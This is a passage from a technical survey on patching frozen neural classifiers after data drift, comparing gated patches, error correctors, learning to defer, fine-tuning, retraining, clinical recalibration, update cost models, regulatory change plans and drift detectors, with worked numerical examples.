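The dimension n in these theorems can be much smaller than the number of activations. In their 2018 paper, Gorban and colleagues tested separability on 13,233 photographs of 5,749 famous people. FaceNet, a face recognition network, turned each photograph into 128 numbers, which they reduced to 57 principal components. With α = 0.8, 31% of the photographs could not be separated from the rest. When they scaled every vector to the same length, the data were about as separable as evenly spread points in 16 dimensions.

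The theorem's guarantee depends strongly on dimension. For evenly spread points with α = 0.8 and θ = 0.01, it covers about 4 billion points in 57 dimensions but only 18 in 16. An owner who took the number of activations as the dimension would expect far too much from a linear gate.

Clusters violate the density condition because they concentrate a lot of the probability in a small region. The photographs form clusters because several may show the same person. Of the 4,058 inseparable photographs, only 55 were inseparable from a photograph of somebody else. Clustering makes it harder to separate one photograph from the rest, but a gate cannot generalise without it. A corrector built on a few errors from a cluster will probably catch the others if the cluster consists entirely of errors. If the cluster also contains correct answers, a linear corrector may be unable to fix the errors without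 flagging the correct answers too.

Gorban and colleagues therefore proposed in 2021 to divide the data into clusters and build a separate corrector for each. They also proved a much more demanding version of the theorem that counts clusters instead of points. With α = 0.9 and clusters of radius 0.1, it allows 30 clusters in 50 dimensions, whereas the original theorem allows about 300 million points with the same settings.

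The corrector was tested on a convolutional network that classified small photographs from nine classes of CIFAR-10. The network correctly classified 84% of its training images and 73% of new ones. The corrector was built from the network's right and wrong answers on the training images, using 20 principal components and ten clusters. On the new images, it caught about 70% of the network's errors and wrongly flagged about 30% of its correct answers.

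Out of 1,000 new images, the network would get 270 wrong, and the corrector would flag 189 of these along with 219 correct answers. The network is right on 54% of the flagged images, so a patch would raise accuracy only if it were right on more of them than that. The test was also easier than a drift, because the new images came from the same source as the training images and the corrector had about 7,000 known errors to learn from. An owner may have a few hundred just after a drift.

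The clearest advantage was speed. Training the network took about ten hours on a laptop, while a ten-cluster corrector for a related task, recognising a tenth class, took 1.32 seconds. More clusters were not always better. Performance on the related task collapsed with 300 clusters and 300 components, when each linear rule was fitted to only about 170 images.

### Rejecting an answer

Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024), in *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*, drop the assumption of high dimension. Their corrector scores each of the base classifier's answers and rejects those below a threshold. For each class, they set the threshold so that a chosen share Δ of the known errors falls below it.

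The share of future errors below the threshold may be smaller than Δ, because the known errors are only a sample. With M known errors, the corrector will reject a future error with a probability of at least

(Δ − ε)(1 − 2e^(−2Mε²))

for whichever ε between 0 and Δ makes this largest. If Δ is 0.9, this guarantees that it catches 67% of errors when M is 50, 82% when M is 500 and 87% when M is 5,000. The data can have any distribution, but new cases must come from the same one as the labelled cases. After a drift, an owner can therefore count only errors from after the change.

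The corrector was tested on photographs of broken Roman pottery in five classes. Judging by its accuracy on each class, the base classifier was right on about 42% of the 887 test pieces. The corrector accepted 157 of the classifier's answers, of which 69% were right. It rejected the other 730, including about 260 correct ones. This could be useful if an archaeologist can examine the rejected pieces, but most of the pieces would still have to be classified by hand.

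In two of the five classes, the corrector accepted a larger share of errors than the guaranteed limit. It accepted 7 of 12 errors (58%) in one class, where the limit was 39%, and 11 of 15 (73%) in the other, where the limit was 46%. Tyukin and colleagues attribute this to the small numbers. That could easily explain the first result, but if the true share in the second class were 46%, a result at least this high would occur only about 3% of the time. They also used the same scarce data to design the scores and set the thresholds, which breaks one of the theorem's conditions and may have made the limits too low.

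C. K. Chow analysed this kind of choice, known as the reject option, in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of d. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so rejecting it is better when 1 − p > d. A gate that uses the patch whenever the base classifier is more likely wrong than right follows this rule with d = 0.5, which amounts to treating the patch as right half the time on every input.

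### Learning to defer

Learning to defer replaces the fixed cost d with the other decision-maker's chance of being wrong on that input. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, study a model that either classifies a case itself or passes it to an expert, such as a doctor. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets the cost of deferring at 1 if the expert is wrong and 0 if the expert is right, plus an optional charge for the expert's time. Without that charge, the resulting rule is to use whichever of the model and the expert is more likely to be right, the same rule Jitkrittum and colleagues give for two classifiers.

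Suppose a base classifier trained only on letters receives a smudged character. Given the image, there is a 35% chance that it is the letter O, 30% the digit 0, 20% a D and 15% a Q. The base classifier answers "letter O" and the patch answers "digit 0". Each answer is probably wrong. A gate that predicts only the base classifier's errors would use the patch, lowering the chance of a correct answer from 35% to 30%.

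A third option, asking a clerk who has the original document, can change the decision. If an error costs 1, the clerk's time costs 0.25, and the clerk would misread the character only 5% of the time, then asking the clerk costs 0.30 on average, compared with 0.65 for keeping the base classifier's answer.

The expert in this research is a fixed decision-maker, and the model adapts to it during training. In patching, the base classifier is also fixed, so it could take the expert's place. The patch would get one extra output meaning "use the base classifier's answer". For each training case, the loss would be 0 for choosing the correct class and 1 for choosing a wrong one. The loss for choosing the extra output would be 0 if the base classifier was right and 1 if it was wrong.

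Mozannar and Sontag turn costs like these into a loss function (the quantity that training is meant to reduce) and prove that it is consistent, meaning that minimising it with unlimited data and a flexible enough model gives the best possible rule. Kauschke and Lehmann trained the patch and gate separately, each for its own task, so neither learned to make this comparison. Joint training seems worth trying, but consistency doesn't guarantee better results with the few hundred labelled cases available just after a drift.

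### Confidence as a free gate

Most neural classifiers already produce a number that could serve as a simple gate. Their last step, softmax, turns the class scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest of these is the classifier's confidence. For scores of 5, 2 and 1, the confidence is 0.94. An owner could send every case with a confidence below 0.8 to the patch, without training a gate.

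Confidence can be misleading on unfamiliar inputs. A network trained only on letters has to divide its confidence among letters, so it may classify a handwritten digit 1 as an I with near certainty. Confidence also depends on the size of the scores. Doubling the three scores above raises it from 0.94 to 0.997, so an odd image that produces large activations can get a higher confidence than an ordinary one.

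*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger et al., 2022) criticises how researchers test confidence and similar signals. Four research fields work on detecting failures, each with its own metrics and baselines, so their results are hard to compare. The paper also objects to tests that consider only failures on images whose labels have changed, such as pictures of new objects, and ignore those on altered images that keep their labels. A confidence gate could do well on one kind of change and badly on the other. Kauschke and Lehmann's streams include both, since NIST-appear adds new characters and NIST-flip turns familiar ones upside down.

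Jaeger and colleagues want researchers to measure directly how well a signal detects failures, because even a well-calibrated signal may not detect them. Confidence is well calibrated when, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A classifier that is right on 60% of cases and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot be used to decide which answers to accept because it is the same for every input.

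Like the boiler classifier, a frozen base classifier can be as confident in its errors after a drift as in its correct answers. Recent labels can partly fix this. The owner could group cases by the base classifier's confidence and compare its test-then-train accuracy with the patch's in each group. If the base classifier is now right on only 60% of the cases where its confidence exceeds 0.9, and the patch is right on 85% of them, the patch should answer those cases. However, this method can't separate errors from correct answers that have the same confidence.

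### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Labels are slow and expensive to collect, so a way to find errors without them would be useful. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg and colleagues (2022) take on a more modest task, which is to predict from unlabelled data how well a model performs after its data have shifted. Even this prediction is impossible without some assumption about what has changed.

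Suppose a factory's classifier accepts bolts whose length is within 0.5 mm of a target, and 900 out of 1,000 bolts pass. If the customer's tolerance is still 0.5 mm, the classifier is always right. But suppose the customer has begun to refuse bolts that are more than 0.2 mm off, which makes 300 of the accepted bolts unacceptable. The classifier is then right only 70% of the time.

The bolts and the classifier's activations, answers and confidences are identical in both worlds. Any method that uses only this information must estimate the same accuracy in both, so it will be off by at least 15 percentage points in one of them. A gate trained without new labels would flag the same bolts in both worlds, even though the classifier makes no errors in the first.

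An assumption about the drift can make up for the missing labels. In the earlier example of flu and colds, 80% of flu patients and 20% of cold patients have a fever, so when a fifth of all patients have flu, 32% have a fever. Suppose the share with a fever rises to 50%. If only the frequencies of the two diseases have changed, the clinic can work out without any new diagnoses that half of all patients now have flu.

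But the assumption may be wrong. If a new cold virus has raised the share of cold patients with a fever to 42.5%, half of all patients will again have a fever, although only a fifth have flu. A feverish patient then has flu with probability 32% instead of 80%. The clinic's temperature records would be the same in both cases. If the clinic made the wrong assumption, it would diagnose flu in many patients with colds.

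A few labels can reveal that the classifier is making errors. If the customer has tightened the requirements, there is a 97% chance that a random sample of ten bolts will include at least one that the classifier gets wrong. Finding out that the misclassified bolts are those between 0.2 and 0.5 mm off target takes more labels, and it would take many more if the error region were a set of images instead of a range of lengths.

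## Patching compared with fine-tuning and retraining

When a neural classifier's data have drifted, its owner has five main options. Two leave the classifier frozen and add a patch, either gated or ungated. Two others continue training the existing network, either just its last layers or all its weights (full fine-tuning). The fifth, full retraining, trains a new network from scratch on old and new data.

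| Option | New labels | Training compute | Old data | Cost per prediction | Access to the network | What to revalidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated patch | Few | Low | None | Slightly higher | Read activations | Combined system, mainly where the patch answers |
| Ungated patch | Few | Low | None | About the same | Read activations | Every answer |
| Last layers | Few to many | Low | None | Same | Change the last layers | Every answer |
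| Full fine-tuning | Many | Medium to high | Some, to limit forgetting | Same | Change all weights | Every answer |
| Full retraining | Many | Highest | All of it | Same | None | A new model |

Whether old data are needed depends on what the classifier still has to handle. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes full-history retraining, which uses all the data so far, from a sliding window, which discards the older samples. A sliding window avoids the need for an archive, but the new network may fail on old kinds of input that still turn up occasionally.

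Freezing the base classifier limits which answers can change only if the patch has a gate, which keeps some of the old answers in use. Without a gate, the patch replaces every answer, so the owner has as much to check as after fine-tuning.

### Ten methods on ten streams

Kauschke and Lehmann compared ten methods on their ten streams of handwritten characters. Seven were patches (one ungated and six gated), and the other three were last-layer training, full fine-tuning and the unaltered base classifier. They ran each method ten times with each of the three network designs. The table shows how often each method came first across the 30 combinations of stream and design. A tie counts as a win for each tied method, and in some combinations no method recovered.

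| Method | Average accuracy | Final accuracy | Recovery speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated patch | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Six gated patches together | 11 | 10 | 17 |
| Last layers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 4 | 12 | 2 |

The ungated patch was usually best over the whole period after the drift, while full fine-tuning was most often best at the end. Kauschke and Lehmann argue that this is because a fine-tuned network can adjust all its layers and so eventually fit the new data more closely, but adapts slowly if it has many layers. On NIST-flip with a convolutional network, the ungated patch needed about 7,900 labelled images to recover, compared with about 40,000 for full fine-tuning.

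The counts for final accuracy make fine-tuning look better than it was, because the seven patches competed with one another for first place. In a direct comparison, the ungated patch and full fine-tuning each finished ahead in 15 of the 30 combinations. On average accuracy, the ungated patch won 24 of them. (The summary of first places also seems to contain a small mistake. The detailed results give the ungated patch 9 wins in final accuracy and full fine-tuning 13.)

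Some of the wins are too small to be meaningful. On MNIST-remap with a fully connected network, final accuracy was 95.43% for fine-tuning and 95.38% for the ungated patch, while repeated runs on that stream typically differed by about 0.4 points. The next table shows some larger differences, with average accuracy first and final accuracy second, in per cent.

| Stream and network | Ungated patch | Last layers | Full fine-tuning |
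|---|---|---|---|
| NIST-appear, convolutional | 91.44 / 94.51 | 91.40 / 94.95 | 90.33 / 95.03 |
| NIST-flip, convolutional | 90.48 / 93.77 | 71.30 / 88.40 | 65.60 / 88.58 |
| NIST-remap, fully connected | 78.71 / 84.48 | 64.58 / 79.29 | 70.32 / 85.94 |
| NIST-transfer, fully connected | 65.87 / 73.35 | 36.57 / 55.86 | 27.74 / 51.24 |
| MNIST-flip, residual | 95.15 / 97.35 | 63.01 / 75.90 | 94.17 / 97.96 |

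With fully connected and convolutional networks, fine-tuning finished at most 1.5 points ahead of the ungated patch but up to 22 points behind it. The patch is therefore safer for an owner who doesn't know how severe the drift is.

Fine-tuning had the better final accuracy in six of ten streams for the fully connected networks and six of ten for the residual networks. This fits the idea that large networks reach higher final accuracy, but the convolutional networks are an exception, because patching had the better final accuracy in seven of their ten streams. On NIST, the convolutional network is much smaller than its patch. The patches were all shallow, which seems to explain their fast recovery better than their size does.

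Surprisingly, the residual networks adapted quickly under full fine-tuning, even though they are the deepest of the three designs. On NIST-appear, the fine-tuned residual network beat every other method on every measure. Like residual networks, vision transformers add each block's output to its input, so they might adapt quickly too.

### Starting weights

The comparison is also confounded because patches start from random weights, whereas last-layer training and fine-tuning start from the weights the base classifier learned before the drift. To isolate the effect of the starting weights, Kauschke and Lehmann repeated last-layer training with the trainable layers starting from random weights and the same frozen layers below.

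On NIST-flip with a residual network, last-layer training averaged 49.43% starting from inherited weights and 85.95% starting from random ones. On NIST-appear, where the drift is milder, inherited weights did better, at 87.44% compared with 84.29% for random ones.

The next table sets the two starts beside the ungated patch, again as average accuracy in per cent.

| Stream and network | Last layers, inherited | Last layers, random | Ungated patch |
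|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-flip, residual | 63.01 | 90.75 | 95.15 |
| NIST-flip, convolutional | 71.30 | 88.76 | 90.48 |
| NIST-remap, convolutional | 85.92 | 92.24 | 93.67 |
| NIST-appear, convolutional | 91.40 | 90.97 | 91.44 |
| NIST-flip, fully connected | 58.54 | 57.54 | 76.25 |

In the first three rows, starting the last layers from random weights closes 82% to 91% of the gap between last-layer training and the patch, so most of the patch's advantage there came from its own random start. This isn't surprising for the convolutional networks, because their trainable layers closely resemble a patch. In the fully connected network, random weights didn't help at all. Last-layer training there means training almost the whole network, so the patch's 18-point lead probably comes from having far fewer layers to train.

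Kauschke and Lehmann suggest that inherited weights lead training into poor local minima, where no small change to the weights helps although better weights exist elsewhere. That seems unlikely for the residual networks, because only their output layer is trained, and a single layer on fixed features has no poor local minima under the usual classification loss. A simpler explanation is that the network starts out assigning the old labels with high confidence, and training takes a long time to reverse this.

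The proposed rule of thumb is to keep the inherited weights if the base classifier is still right on more than half of the new cases. The evidence for this threshold is thin. The fully connected network was right on only 14% of NIST-flip, yet inherited weights were still slightly better there. The residual network was right on 52% of MNIST-rotate, but random weights were better by 0.2 points. Inherited weights did better in 13 of all 30 combinations, eight of them with fully connected networks. An owner could instead train the last layers from both inherited and random weights and compare the test-then-train accuracy of the two versions after a few batches.

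Kauschke and Lehmann propose applying the same idea to patches. The owner would train a patch on the old data before any drift, then use the base classifier's accuracy on the first labelled batch after a drift to decide whether to keep the patch's weights or replace them with random ones. Nobody seems to have tested the reverse for full fine-tuning, resetting only the last layers and then training the whole network.

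### The missing competitor

Patching was compared only with other ways of updating the same network batch by batch. The ten methods did not include the usual remedy, full retraining on old and new data, so the results can't show that patching is better than full retraining.

NIST-flip gives some idea of what retraining might have achieved. The convolutional base classifier trained for ten epochs on 30,000 upright characters, and networks of this design scored 97.77% on unaltered images. Turning every character upside down doesn't make the task harder for a network that has never learned the upright ones, so a new network trained the same way on 30,000 flipped characters should also reach about 98%. The stream supplied 60,000 flipped characters, but the ungated patch finished at 93.77%.

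On that stream, retraining would probably have beaten every method in the comparison by about four points, but only after 30 batches of labels, whereas the patch had recovered after eight. This suggests patching first and retraining later, if the owner can store the labelled cases and is free to replace the model.

### Drift outside the laboratory

Kauschke and Lehmann made their data streams by altering images of characters. Three years later, *Wild-Time* (2022) was an early attempt at more realistic data. It collected seven datasets from different fields in which drift had occurred naturally over time, and it included a procedure for evaluating methods that learn incrementally as data arrive.

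*When to Retrain* tested a linear classifier on records of network traffic and loans. In one set of tests, the classifier learned from every labelled case as it arrived. In the other, it changed only when it was retrained on recent data. The table shows percentage accuracy after the drift.

| Data | Frozen, never retrained | Frozen, retrained on a schedule | Updated after each case, never retrained |
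|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusions | 28.7 | 84.4 | 96.0 |
| Loan defaults | 48.9 | 70.4 | 71.5 |

In the study, frequent small updates did at least as well as occasional retraining, which is encouraging for a patch that trains on every new batch. However, the updates changed the deployed model itself, the labels arrived immediately, and retraining used only a small buffer of recent cases. The drift was also only partly real, because the study added simulated changes to both datasets.

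In one dataset that the study rejected, a collection of 590,000 card payments, 190 of the 428 features had clearly changed between the first half and the second, but the classifier's accuracy didn't consistently fall. ADWIN, a standard drift detector, raised so many false alarms on these data that it used up the whole retraining budget too early in 51 of 54 trial configurations. Patching the model at every such alarm would also have wasted effort.

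In some deployed systems, full retraining is so easy that patching has little advantage. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a model that helps choose hardware for training jobs by predicting how fast they will run. The system retrains the model every night on the last 30 days of data, about 750,000 job attempts. Labeling takes no extra work because the system measures the speed of every job it places and adds it to the data. Each night's model is a separate, unchangeable version, and a pointer determines which version the rest of the system uses.

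*On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that training only once made most models' sales forecasts less than 5% worse. Training once saved about 90% of the computing time, and retraining every month saved about 75%. The study covered sales forecasting, not classification, but its result is still a reason to measure how much accuracy an ageing model has lost before choosing a remedy.

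### Recalibrating or refitting clinical models

Medical researchers began studying how much of an old model to change before the patching literature existed, and they have worked mostly with small models. A typical clinical model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each risk factor by a coefficient, adds the products and a constant called the intercept, and converts the sum into a probability.

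The owner of a regression model that predicts risk can recalibrate it by changing only the intercept, or by also multiplying all the coefficients by one factor. Refitting instead estimates every coefficient again. Recalibration resembles a very small patch because it learns one or two numbers that correct the output and leaves the relative importance of the risk factors unchanged.

*External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* tried all three updates on a model that predicts heart and lung complications after lung surgery. The simplest changed the intercept from −2.465 to −3.119. This multiplies the predicted odds of a complication by e^(−0.654), or 0.52, so a predicted risk of 20% becomes 11.5%. The second update also multiplied the coefficients by about 1.34.

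Refitting changed the model much more. The coefficient for open-chest surgery went from 0.497 to −0.917, so this factor now lowered the predicted risk instead of raising it. The reversal could reflect a real difference between hospitals, or it could come from fitting too many coefficients to too few patients. Despite the larger changes to the model, the AUC, the probability that the model gives a patient with a complication a higher risk than a patient without one, rose only from 0.694 to 0.703.

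*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that any regular updating was better than none, but that refitting never did better than recalibration. Refitting often needed much more data to match recalibration, probably because it estimates more parameters. Updating can also worsen calibration when nothing has changed. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that, in simulations with a constant event rate, the updated models were less well calibrated than the model that was not updated.

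Davis and colleagues developed a test that recommends how much of a model to update. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes how they used it to monitor a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, the test led to one retraining and two recalibrations. The resulting model was better calibrated than the original, which overestimated the risk, and than a model retrained every year.

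*Learning from drops* gives a similar rule for choosing between recalibration and refitting. If the model still ranks patients well but its probabilities are consistently too high or too low, recalibration may be enough. If the relation between risk factors and the outcome has changed substantially, the model may need refitting.

The same distinction applies to neural classifiers. In the earlier example of flu and colds, flu spread from a fifth of patients to half, which multiplied the odds of flu by four. Changing the intercept corrects this exactly, without a patch or a gate. But adjusting the output probabilities cannot give a network the features that distinguish upside-down letters, so NIST-flip needs a patch or more extensive training. Recalibration is worth trying first because it needs very few labels, and a single labelled batch may show whether it has worked.

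### What an update costs and saves

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, express the choice as a sum of costs. Let N be the number of predictions in each period, e the cost of an error, c the cost of retraining and r the number of retrainings. Then

total cost = eN × (α·r + the sum of the error rates in all periods)

where α = c/(eN). This ratio is the cost of one retraining divided by what the owner would lose in one period if every prediction were wrong. The formula works for any kind of update, because c can equally be the cost of a patch.

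Suppose an online shop uses a classifier to sort photographs of returned clothes into "resell" and "reject". It handles 10,000 returns a week, and each error costs €2, so eN is €20,000. The shop moves to a warehouse with different lighting, and the error rate rises from 5% to 15%. An ungated patch would cost €2,000, mostly for labels, and bring the error rate down to 8%. Full retraining would cost €30,000 and bring it back to 5%.

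| Option | α | Cost of the update | Cost of errors per week | Total over 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0 | €0 | €3,000 | €78,000 |
| Ungated patch | 0.1 | €2,000 | €1,600 | €43,600 |
| Full retraining | 1.5 | €30,000 | €1,000 | €56,000 |

The patch is cheapest over half a year. Retraining costs €28,000 more but saves a further €600 a week, so it becomes cheaper than the patch after about 47 weeks. The shop should retrain if it expects the new conditions to last a year or more, and patch if another drift is likely sooner.

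This calculation assumes that each update takes effect at once. If the shop needs six weeks to collect labels and test the new model, it could use a patch in the meantime. Over two years, the patch alone would cost €168,400. Retraining alone would cost €146,000, including the cost of the old model's errors during those six weeks. Patching first and then retraining would cost €139,600.

The error rates in the formula must be measured on the inputs the classifier actually receives. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) gives the example of a house-price model after studio flats have changed in price but mansions have not. If nearly all requests concern mansions, retraining saves very little.

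Regol and colleagues also prove that if replacing one period's model with the next period's never changes the error rate by more than L, the best schedule for T periods has at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. For a slow drift in the shop, with L = 0.01, T = 26 and α = 1.5, the limit is 13 retrainings.

This limit is quite loose, because it rules out retraining altogether only if one retraining costs more than €125,000. Retraining can't pay at any price above €36,400. A single retraining could save at most that much, if it were done in week 13 and lowered the error rate by 13 points for the remaining 14 weeks, and each further retraining would add less.

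Future error rates are harder to estimate, because the owner has to predict the accuracy of models that don't exist yet. Regol and colleagues fit a simple regression to the results of a few earlier models and use it to forecast the cost of retraining and of waiting. To allow for uncertainty, they compare forecasts set high enough that the actual cost should exceed them only 5% of the time. Over a range of retraining costs, this method had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets.

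On electricity price data, it adjusted well when retraining was expensive. It retrained 0.1 times on average, while the best schedule in hindsight never retrained. When retraining was cheap, it retrained too rarely. It averaged 2.5 retrainings and 75% accuracy, while the best schedule had 5.6 retrainings and reached 83%. Drift detectors retrained equally often in both cases because they don't take costs into account.

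A retrained model can also be worse than the old one, for example if a broken sensor has corrupted the recent data. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, therefore add two cheaper responses to retraining: alerting a person, and returning to the previous model. Every new model must pass a trial before it is used. They expected this policy to match or beat simpler ones everywhere, but in tests on 13 streams it did not. When retraining was cheap, frequent retraining worked best. At higher costs, the three-response policy did better on four streams than scheduled retraining, retraining after every drift alarm, or doing nothing, though only within a limited range of costs on each.

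When a retraining cost no more than a single error, removing the trial improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 streams. In the shop, a retraining costs as much as 15,000 errors, so this result is weak evidence about whether a trial would be worthwhile there. With or without a trial, patching makes a rollback easy, because the old model is still in place and the owner only has to switch the patch off.

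### Updates to approved medical devices

If a regulator has approved the classifier, regulatory review of an update can cost more than the update itself. For changes that a manufacturer can foresee, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure called a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, their possible effects, and how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them.

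FDA reviews the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with the application to market the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan, including significant ones, without a new submission for each (McDermott+, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*), but still has to validate them as the plan describes. A significant change that the plan doesn't cover usually needs a new submission.

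The rules are still developing. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that an international forum of regulators has published guidance on such plans for software, aimed at harmonising national rules. In a discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asks for comments on how to evaluate and monitor medical devices that use generative AI.

Freezing the base classifier probably doesn't exempt a patch from these rules, because the guidance concerns modifications to the device. A manufacturer who wants to use patches would have to plan for them before the drift occurs. The plan might specify the patch's design, the source of its labels and the accuracy it must reach on a set of test cases before release.

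This matters most for a patch that trains on every new batch. If the shop's classifier were a medical device and each change needed a €20,000 review, weekly updates would cost €520,000 over 26 weeks, far more than the cost of all the errors they could prevent. If a plan covered the weekly updates, the manufacturer would not need repeated submissions and would pay only for the validation.

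## Keeping, reusing and retiring patches

When every update costs money or needs validation, an owner doesn't want to patch after each bad week. Kauschke and Fürnkranz begin patching once they detect a decay in the base classifier's performance, but decay is hard to judge from small batches. A classifier with a 10% error rate makes an average of 20 errors per batch of 200 cases, and about one batch in ten will contain 26 or more by chance.

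### Detecting a drift

In *Beta Distribution Drift Detection for Adaptive Classifiers*, Fleckenstein, Kauschke and Fürnkranz (2019) keep a running estimate of the error rate as a beta distribution, a curve over error rates from 0 to 1 that shows how plausible each one is. The parameter α roughly counts past errors, and β past correct answers. The average is α/(α + β), and the curve narrows as the counts grow. After 30 errors and 70 correct answers, a true error rate of 40% is still plausible, but after 300 and 700 it is not.

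The method has three steps:

1. Set α to π₀n₀ and β to (1 − π₀)n₀, where π₀ is the classifier's known error rate and n₀ is the size of the first batch.
2. When the labels for a batch arrive, find the ranges that contain the middle 95% and the middle 99.7% of the distribution. Signal a warning if the batch's error rate is above the first range, and a drift if it is above the second. After a drift, return α and β to their starting values.
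3. Divide α and β by a decay factor, then add the batch's errors to α and its correct answers to β.

The decay factor is 1.1 + e^(−0.15(t − 7)), where t is the number of batches since the last reset. It starts at about 4 and falls towards 1.1, so old batches get more weight the longer the classifier goes without a reset.

The table follows a classifier with a known error rate of 10% through three batches of 200 cases.

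| Batch | Errors | Error rate | Warning above | Drift above | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.3% | None |
| 2 | 33 | 16.5% | 15.8% | 18.3% | Warning |
| 3 | 48 | 24.0% | 19.7% | 22.3% | Drift |

α starts at 20 and β at 180. After the first batch, α is 20/3.96 + 24 = 29.1 and β is 180/3.96 + 176 = 221.5. The limit for a drift rises by five points in two batches because the method counts the extra errors as part of the classifier's normal performance. A drift that builds slowly enough could therefore escape detection.

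Fleckenstein and colleagues compared their detector with two older ones, DDM and EDDM. DDM monitors the average error rate and its standard deviation, and EDDM monitors the distance between consecutive errors. One test used streams of random bits whose average changed 30 times, once every 600 bits. The table gives the percentages of missed drifts and false alarms, in that order.

| Size of the change | DDM | EDDM | Beta distribution |
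|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 55.8 / 3.1 | 40.7 / 17.2 | 3.1 / 5.2 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 22.5 / 2.2 | 9.2 / 18.3 | 0.0 / 9.4 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 1.2 / 2.0 | 0.0 / 22.0 | 0.0 / 6.2 |

The new detector missed far fewer small drifts, but DDM raised fewer false alarms at every size of change. Fleckenstein and colleagues still call the new detector robust against false positives.

False alarms could become more common in a long stable period. The beta distribution describes uncertainty about the classifier's average error rate, but the error rate of a single batch also varies by chance. With batches of 200, α and β eventually add up to 2,200. For a classifier with a steady error rate of 10%, the limit for detecting a drift is then only about 12%, which the classifier exceeds by chance in about one batch in seven. In the random-bit tests, the changes were at most ten batches apart, so this problem had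 little time to develop.

In the other tests, a second classifier started training at a warning and replaced the first when a drift followed. On a stream where the boundary between the classes rotated by 20 degrees at a time, accuracy was 60.5% without a detector and between 92.2% and 93.2% with any of the three detectors, so having a detector can matter much more than which one it is. On real electricity prices, the beta detector raised accuracy from 72.7% to 73.1%, while the other two lowered it slightly. None of these tests used a patch, but an owner could similarly start training a patch at a warning and switch it on when a drift follows.

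Once a patch is in use, the owner should monitor two error rates. If the error rate of the whole patched classifier rises, the data have probably drifted again. If the base classifier's error rate falls, the old conditions may have returned. Fleckenstein and colleagues test only for increases, but the lower limit of the same distribution could be used to detect a fall.

### When the old conditions return

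A frozen base classifier becomes useful again when the old conditions return, but only if the gate sends inputs to it. Kauschke and Lehmann tested this with 70,000 handwritten digits in 100 batches. The first 35,000 were upright, the next 20,000 were flipped horizontally and vertically, and the last 15,000 were upright again.

The gated patch did no better than last-layer training or full fine-tuning when the upright digits returned. The base classifier could still classify them as well as before, but the gate kept sending digits to the patch because, during the flipped period, it had trained only on flipped digits, most of which the base classifier got wrong.

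Kauschke and Lehmann fixed this with rehearsal. They stored some batches of upright digits and mixed them in equal numbers with each new batch when they trained the gate. The gate started using the base classifier as soon as the upright digits returned, but accuracy was slightly lower during the flipped period because the gate had to represent both conditions.

Rehearsal requires old data, which a gated patch otherwise doesn't need. The old images might not need labels, though. If the base classifier is right on 99% of them, the owner can mark them all "no error" and be wrong about only 1%.

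The method also depends on identifying which condition applies to an input from the input itself. This is usually possible with flipped digits, but not when two labels swap, because the stored cases then contradict the new ones.

Kauschke and Lehmann also describe a simpler remedy, which is to score the base classifier on each labelled batch after a drift and switch back to it if its accuracy has recovered. This works for swapped labels too. However, the system makes avoidable errors until the first labels arrive.

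### One patch for each kind of drift

Rehearsing upright digits preserves accuracy only on the original, upright condition. If the stream alternated between upright and flipped digits, a single patch that kept training would gradually lose accuracy on the flipped ones. *Mending is Better than Ending* (Kauschke, Fleckenstein and Fürnkranz, 2019) therefore uses an ensemble of patches.

In the version in Kauschke's thesis, each patch covers one kind of drift. When a new kind appears, the base classifier makes a characteristic pattern of errors, and the system trains a new patch for that kind of drift. A separately trained recurrent network, called the conductor, sets each patch's weight. When a kind of drift ends, the conductor lowers the weight of its patch but can quickly raise it again later.

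A recurrent network processes a sequence while keeping a summary of earlier steps, so it could help with drifts that can't be detected from a single input. If the labels for 2 and 4 are swapped, for example, the images look the same as before, but a run of errors on 2s and 4s would show which patch to use.

Kauschke concludes that Ensemble Patching handles recurring conditions very well, and also recommends it for adapting a general model to individual users. However, the conductor is another network that has to learn from limited data, and its task is harder than choosing between two models, as an ordinary gate does. Because ordinary gates already have difficulties, it makes sense to compare the conductor with a simple method, such as using whichever patch was most accurate on the last labelled batch.

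Keeping several models for recurring drift is an older idea. Elwell and Polikar (2011), in *Incremental Learning of Concept Drift in Nonstationary Environments*, train a new classifier on every batch and combine them all with weights that change over time. After 100 batches, such a system has 100 classifiers, even if the stream only alternates between two conditions, for which a base classifier and one patch are enough. *Fingerprinting Concepts in Data Streams with Supervised and Unsupervised Meta-Information* (2026) instead stores a description of each condition, called a fingerprint, and compares new data with it to find a classifier worth reusing.

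The value of keeping a stored patch depends on how quickly the system could learn a new one. *Recall or Relearn?* (2026) analyses this choice for tabular models with fixed weights. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the expected gain from recalling an old condition equals a normalised area on the learning curve, apart from a term for the first batch. An owner can therefore use learning curves measured before deployment to estimate the gain.

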